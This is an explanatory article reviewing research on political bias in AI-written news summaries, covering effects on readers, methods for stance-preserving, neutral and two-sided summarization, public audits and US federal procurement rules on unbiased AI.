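For hashtags with positive summaries, the estimated effect on the happiness of later posts was −0.041 (standard error 0.041). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.04, so positive summaries are unlikely to have made later posts more than slightly happier. Negative summaries had no detectable effect either.

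Many users may never have seen the summaries, because they had to scroll down to a folded box and click it to read the full text. The study also measured the emotions of people who posted, not the political opinions of people who only read. The result shows that a biased summary doesn't automatically change a public discussion, but an AI summary at the top of search results is much harder to miss.

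### A small shift in a close election

Even a shift of one percentage point could matter in a very close election. Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, 10 percent of them regularly read political news summaries, and a consistent slant makes 1 percent of those readers switch from one candidate to the other. The number of people who switch is

5,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 5,000.

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. If 5,000 of his voters had switched to Donald Trump, his lead would have shrunk by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Biden would have won by fewer than 2,000 votes.

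This calculation depends on generous assumptions. The 1 percent comes from the covert experiment on basic income, an issue that Velez and colleagues chose because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election but acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close one. The calculation also assumes that every summarizer favours the same candidate, that other news doesn't counteract the slant and that the effect lasts until election day. If only 0.1 percent of readers switched, the margin would change by 1,000 votes, which would decide very few statewide elections.

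It would also be difficult to prove that such a shift had happened. Using the same sample-size formula as for softened articles, an experiment that compared the votes of two groups near 50 percent would need

*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01² = 39,200

people per group to detect a difference of one point reliably. Researchers can reduce this number by asking people about their views beforehand, but most of the experiments on AI persuasion are far too small to detect an effect that could decide a very close race.

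### Possible benefits of calmer news

Xia and colleagues found that browser summaries are usually less angry than their source articles. Calmer news might make people less hostile to the other party and bring back some of those who avoid news because it upsets them. There is little direct evidence yet for either benefit.

The closest experiments concern social media. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested AI summaries in two simulated social networks. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic, but people engaged less. If the same happened with news, some readers might become less angry simply because they had lost interest.

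A summary that removes the anger from a report of serious corruption could mislead readers by making the corruption seem minor. Some browser summaries instead added fear that the article did not express. A useful trial would randomly assign regular news readers to full articles, ordinary summaries or summaries that preserved the original tone. After several months, researchers could compare the groups' hostility toward the other party, their knowledge of the news and how much of it they still read. Adding groups whose summaries consistently favoured one party would also test whether the effects of small slants accumulate.

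## What a fair summary should preserve, and methods for achieving it

Whether a calmer summary is fairer depends on what a summary should preserve. Researchers have pursued three ideals: keeping the author's stance, removing slant, and presenting several perspectives side by side. There are good arguments for each ideal, but the three often conflict.

### Three ideals of fairness

The argument for keeping the author's stance is that a summary stands in for a particular article. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *P^3SUM* that a good summarizer should preserve the author's perspective instead of producing only neutral text. Someone who opens a conservative writer's column presumably wants to know what a conservative thinks. A summary that makes the column sound moderate misleads the reader and misrepresents the writer. Preserving the author's stance also spares software companies from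 deciding where the political centre lies. But if an article is misleading, a summary that preserves its stance will be misleading too.

Removing slant makes more sense for readers who want to know what happened, regardless of the outlet's opinion. They could compare several outlets' reports themselves, but *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this takes effort and some skill at recognizing framing. A neutral summary would make the comparison for them, but somebody has to decide what counts as neutral.

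Presenting several perspectives avoids the need to find neutral wording, which may not exist for a subject like abortion. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) cites evidence that exposure to other views can reduce polarization, and a summary of one side can't provide that exposure. However, including several perspectives makes the summary longer, may give a weak argument the same space as a strong one, and forces many different opinions into two camps.

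### One editorial judged by each ideal

One example from Liu and colleagues, an editorial about the tax cuts introduced under George W. Bush, shows how these ideals conflict. President Obama wanted to extend the cuts for 98 percent of taxpaying families, while Republican leaders insisted on including the rich. The writer calls the case for the top-level cuts "increasingly shaky" and argues that Republicans can't be serious about the deficit without accepting more revenue.

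An older summarizer called T5 simply copied those two claims. Its summary preserves the author's stance, but it is as partisan as the editorial and gives only one side. An invented neutral summary might read:

> Republican leaders want to extend the Bush-era tax cuts for everyone. President Obama wants to extend them for 98 percent of taxpaying families.

Both parties could probably accept this, but a reader couldn't tell that the article was an editorial, let alone what it argued. A two-sided version might be:

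> Critics of the top-level tax cuts say the government needs the revenue to reduce the deficit. Supporters say higher taxes on top earners would discourage investment.

A summarizer would probably have to look outside the editorial to write the last sentence, and a faithfulness check would then count that sentence as unsupported.

Any test that gives these summaries a single bias score has to favour one of the ideals. The neutral summary does best if the score measures distance from the political centre, and T5's does best if it measures change from the article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* treats a summary with a weaker slant than its article as an improvement, whereas Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure if the article's political label changed.

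Even measures that all claim to capture fairness can conflict. *When Bigger Isn't Better* scored 13 models on five of them:

- the share of sentences with a neutral tone
- how equally the summary represents left, centre and right
- how closely its political mix matches that of the source articles
- how many of the people, places and organizations in the articles it mentions
- whether its attitude toward the main ones matches the articles' attitude

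No family of models did well on all five, partly because a summary can't both match its sources and represent every group equally unless the sources are evenly split. Suppose a summarizer reads five articles about the rent bill, of which three lean left, one is centrist and one leans right. A summary with the same 60/20/20 mix matches its sources, but leaves a gap of 40 points between the best and worst represented groups. A summary that gives each group a third has no gap but no longer matches its sources.

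### Steering a summary toward the author's stance

Liu and colleagues first measured how well existing systems preserve stance. A classifier labelled 500 randomly chosen articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. All six systems changed the label in more than half of their summaries, ranging from 55 percent for Pegasus to 62 percent for T5. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, changed it in 59 percent. Human-written summaries were no better, at 57 percent for CNN/DailyMail and 61 percent for the BBC.

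These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Depending on the system, between 22 and 37 percent of the summaries switched from left to right or from right to left. If the classifier had assigned the three labels at random and in equal numbers, 22 percent would have switched. Summarizers are unlikely to reverse an article's politics at least as often as chance would, so many of the reversals are probably labelling errors. Some of the CNN/DailyMail articles weren't about politics, so they had no real stance to classify.

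Liu and colleagues' own system, P3SUM, checks the summary's leaning while writing it. Most LLMs write one word at a time, so a classifier could judge only the part written so far. P3SUM instead uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise in place of the whole summary and gradually turns it into text. This gives the classifier a complete draft to judge at each of 1,000 steps. In each step:

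1. The model uses the article and the noisy text to predict a complete summary.
2. The classifier estimates how well this draft fits the article's political leaning.
3. The program changes the draft slightly, in the direction that improves the fit.
4. It adds some noise back, less each time, and passes the result to the next step.

The draft is a table of numbers that shows how strongly the model favours each possible word in each position, so the program can adjust it by tiny amounts. The adjustment is

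new draft = draft + λ∇*f*(*y* | draft),

where *y* is the article's leaning, *f* is the classifier's score for that leaning, and ∇*f* is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. The number λ controls how hard the program steers. Above a certain strength, the text starts to fall apart.

P3SUM preserved the article's label in 54 to 55 percent of summaries on each of three datasets. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 13.7%" is relative. On CNN/DailyMail, P3SUM scored 55.3 percent and the best rival 48.7, a difference of less than 7 points. On a dataset of political news, it scored less than 1 point higher than Vicuna, a general-purpose LLM that Liu and colleagues had told to respect the article's political bias.

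The steering clearly has an effect, since P3SUM's score on the political articles fell from 54 to 34 percent without it. But the classifier used to steer P3SUM's summaries also scored them, which gives P3SUM an advantage over its rivals. Human evaluators separately checked 150 summaries of political articles and found that 59 percent preserved the stance but only 49 percent were faithful to the facts.

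A summary that preserves an author's stance is of little use if it gets the facts wrong. The tax editorial was one of P3SUM's failures. Its summary described Obama as someone "who has earned less than $250,000", apparently garbling a reference to the families whose tax cuts he wanted to keep, and the classifier labelled the summary right-leaning.

### Writing one neutral summary from three reports

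Lee and colleagues took their standard of neutrality from AllSides. For many news events, the company shows one report each from the left, centre and right, and a neutral roundup by its own editors. The researchers collected 3,564 sets of reports and trained the summarizer BART to produce the roundup from the three reports.

Headlines reveal a lot about framing. After a fatal shooting in Portland, for example, a left-leaning headline referred to a "suspect" and a "protester", and a right-leaning one to a "gunman" and a "victim". The NeuS-Title system therefore takes three articles and their headlines as input, and generates a neutral headline first to guide the summary that follows.

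To measure framing, a program deletes from the summary every word that also appears in the editors' roundup. It looks up the remaining words in a dictionary of emotional ratings, keeps those that are clearly positive or negative, and adds up their arousal scores, which reflect each word's intensity. "Riot" therefore counts against a summary only if the editors did not use it. Lee and colleagues also showed 50 pairs of summaries to people from outside the United States, hoping to keep American partisanship out of the judgments. The program's scores matched the majority's choice of the more biased summary 80 percent of the time.

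The source articles had an average score of 10.40. After BART was trained on the AllSides material, its summaries scored 2.85. The headline step lowered this only slightly, to 2.53, and reduced a measure of factual consistency from 58.5 to 46.0 percent.

One example shows both effects. House Democrats had requested documents from 81 people and organizations close to Donald Trump. Without the headline step, the model copied a right-leaning outlet's complaint that the Russia investigation was "a waste of time and taxpayer money". NeuS-Title described the requests in neutral language but attributed them to the House Intelligence Committee instead of the Judiciary Committee, which had made them.

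Some of the other summarizers in the study made up partisan material. One was summarizing a report that Trump had called a BuzzFeed story "phony", and it added a quotation in which he accused the media of making him look as if he had something to hide. The article contains no such statement. Better protection against invented facts would therefore also remove some slant.

The arousal score misses slant that comes from what a summary includes or omits. Both summaries of the rent bill use calm language, so both would score close to zero despite their opposite slants. The score is also a total rather than an average, so a long summary can score worse than a short one with the same tone. Lee and colleagues aim for a comprehensive summary of differing reports rather than a perfectly neutral text, and they recommend showing it with its sources.

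### Summarizing each side separately

Deas and McKeown tested whether models can write two summaries of the same debate, one for each side. They used material from The Flip Side, which publishes excerpts from opinion pieces on the left and right with a short summary of each side's view. The dataset covers 907 topics, with about ten excerpts each. The models received the excerpts without political labels and had to work out which side each one came from.

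Six political science students rated summaries of 40 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning positions. They judged, among other things, how well each summary captured the side's position, how strongly the side held it, and its reasons. GPT-4o did best of the three models they rated, and its summaries also scored higher than the human-written ones. But its summaries were about twice as long, which gave it more room for reasons.

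All 11 models in the wider test relied more on the first excerpt than on later ones. They often built a summary from one or two excerpts, so a single columnist's argument was presented as the view of "the right". For example, the human-written summary said that the right applauded Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Supreme Court. The summary by the model Mistral instead said that the right claimed Republicans had broken no norms.

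The models also drew less on excerpts with either very emotional or very flat language. If summaries tend to leave out the angriest writers on each side, readers will think both sides are milder than they are. This might reduce hostility, but it would also make the summaries somewhat inaccurate.

Automatic scores for stance, subject and intensity had almost no correlation with the students' ratings of individual summaries. Another automatic measure, AlignScore, may itself be politically biased. In an example from Deas and McKeown, two summaries about Attorney General William Barr and the Mueller report had no noticeable errors, but AlignScore gave the right's summary 94.4 out of 100 and the left's 0.8. It also scored right-leaning summaries higher for most models, so anyone who relied on it for an audit could easily find a slant that wasn't there.

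Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested such measures on 370 summaries whose quality they knew in advance, because they had assembled each one from a list of key points. They used two definitions:

coverage = the side's key points in the summary ÷ all of the side's key points

faithfulness = the side's key points in the summary ÷ all key points in the summary.

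Suppose the rent cap's supporters make three points, and a summary of their case includes two of them plus the opponents' warning about 4,000 missing apartments. Coverage is 2/3 because the summary includes two of the supporters' three points, and faithfulness is 2/3 because two of the summary's three points are theirs. A language model's ratings tracked coverage fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and AlignScore's ratings tracked faithfulness with a correlation of 0.65. AlignScore may be good at comparing two summaries of the same side but unreliable for comparing summaries of the left with summaries of the right.

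Ri and colleagues also got better summaries with a simple method. They had a small Llama model write nine versions, had another model score them for coverage and faithfulness, and kept the best. This worked better than elaborate prompting, such as having several copies of the model debate one another. Training the model on its own best summaries improved the results further. Generating and scoring nine summaries for every one the reader sees could be expensive for a free browser feature. A company could also use this selection method for the other ideals by scoring the versions for preserved stance or neutral wording.

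### What neutral instructions achieve

The easiest measure is to instruct the summarizer to be neutral. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tried four kinds of instructions on mid-sized models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Step-by-step guidance on representing different viewpoints gave the most consistent results. Telling the models each outlet's political leaning tended to make their summaries worse.

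The instructions made the summaries more balanced in some respects but less complete, because all three models mentioned fewer of the people, places and organizations in the articles. The instructions hardly changed whether a summary's tone toward the main people and organizations matched the articles'.

The study also tested a version of Ri and colleagues' idea, in which the largest model in each family compared summaries and picked the fairest. Llama's summaries became more equal between the sides. Gemma's matched the mix of their sources better but got worse on most other measures, and Qwen's hardly changed. The method evidently depends on the largest model's ability to recognize the fairest summary.

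None of these experiments used the models in today's leading products. P3SUM and NeuS were built on small models from 2019, and no published study appears to compare them with current LLMs. The best evidence on newer models comes from Kennedy and colleagues, who told commercial models to write centrist summaries. The judge labelled nearly all of these summaries "centre", although it overused that label.

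Instructing a model to be neutral also provides no way to check whether the summary is neutral, and it is the wrong instruction for an editorial if the reader wants to know what the writer thinks. A browser could reasonably let the reader choose the instruction, or use different ones for opinion pieces and news reports. The second option requires recognizing opinion pieces, which is easy when the page labels them but harder otherwise.

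### Links, disclosure and public audits

A summarizer could also show readers what it left out. Below the first summary of the rent bill, it might link to the passage about the 4,000 apartments, which would help readers notice an important omission. But the summary draws on only four of the article's 12 sentences, so the software would have to choose which of the other eight to link to, and that choice could be slanted too. The links would also take up space, and most people would probably ignore them, as most people in Pew's study ignored the links in Google's AI summaries.

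An easy form of disclosure is a label saying that AI wrote the summary, but this reveals nothing about slant and might even make readers less suspicious, as it did in the experiment with the article on gun regulation. Publishing the summarizer's instructions is more useful because it would expose a deliberate bias like the one in Grok's instructions about Musk and Trump, though not a slant that the model learned in training. Companies may also object that competitors could copy their instructions. For summaries of several articles, a list of the sources would let readers notice if they all came from one political side.

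Only repeated public audits can show whether a product consistently favours a party. The most informative audits would replace entities or swap party labels. Each article could then be summarised once for each party, so the roughly 310 articles needed to detect a gap of 10 percentage points would yield 620 summaries per product. If two people each spent three minutes on every summary, labelling would take 62 hours in total. For a gap of 5 points, it would take about 250 hours. An LLM judge would be much faster, but people would still have to check a sample of its labels.

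Audits need repeating because companies often change their models and instructions. Each round should use new articles, since a company could otherwise adjust its product to the test. Auditors should report changes of stance, added slant and one-sided omissions separately, so that readers can apply their own idea of fairness. Even a good audit would miss some slant. For example, swapping party labels can't detect a summarizer that favours rent control whichever party proposes it, so auditors would also need pairs of articles that argue opposite sides of an issue.

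### US procurement rules

The US government has rules on political bias in the AI it buys, but they don't require tests of summaries. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

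The order applies only to federal purchases and advises the government to be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions or test results.

These principles don't fit summaries well. The ban on partisan judgments applies to those that developers intentionally build in, so a summarizer that accidentally softened one side's articles might not violate it. It is also unclear whether a summary that keeps a columnist's stance would count as partisan or as what the user asked for.

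The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model or system, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. They may also request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. The memo's only example of a summarizer is a tool that condenses reports of cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking is likely to matter more than neutrality. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

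Agencies have since begun applying the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a policy letter in May, and the Pentagon issued guidance in October, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, took a somewhat different approach. Its new contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans embedding partisan judgments, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their LLMs prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must notify the government within seven days of a change that materially increases bias.

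The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers document and productivity tools in which an LLM is an important feature, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It could therefore apply to summarizers that federal employees use. The clause allows the government to run its own automated tests of these tools for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", but lets it decide whether to run them and what to test.
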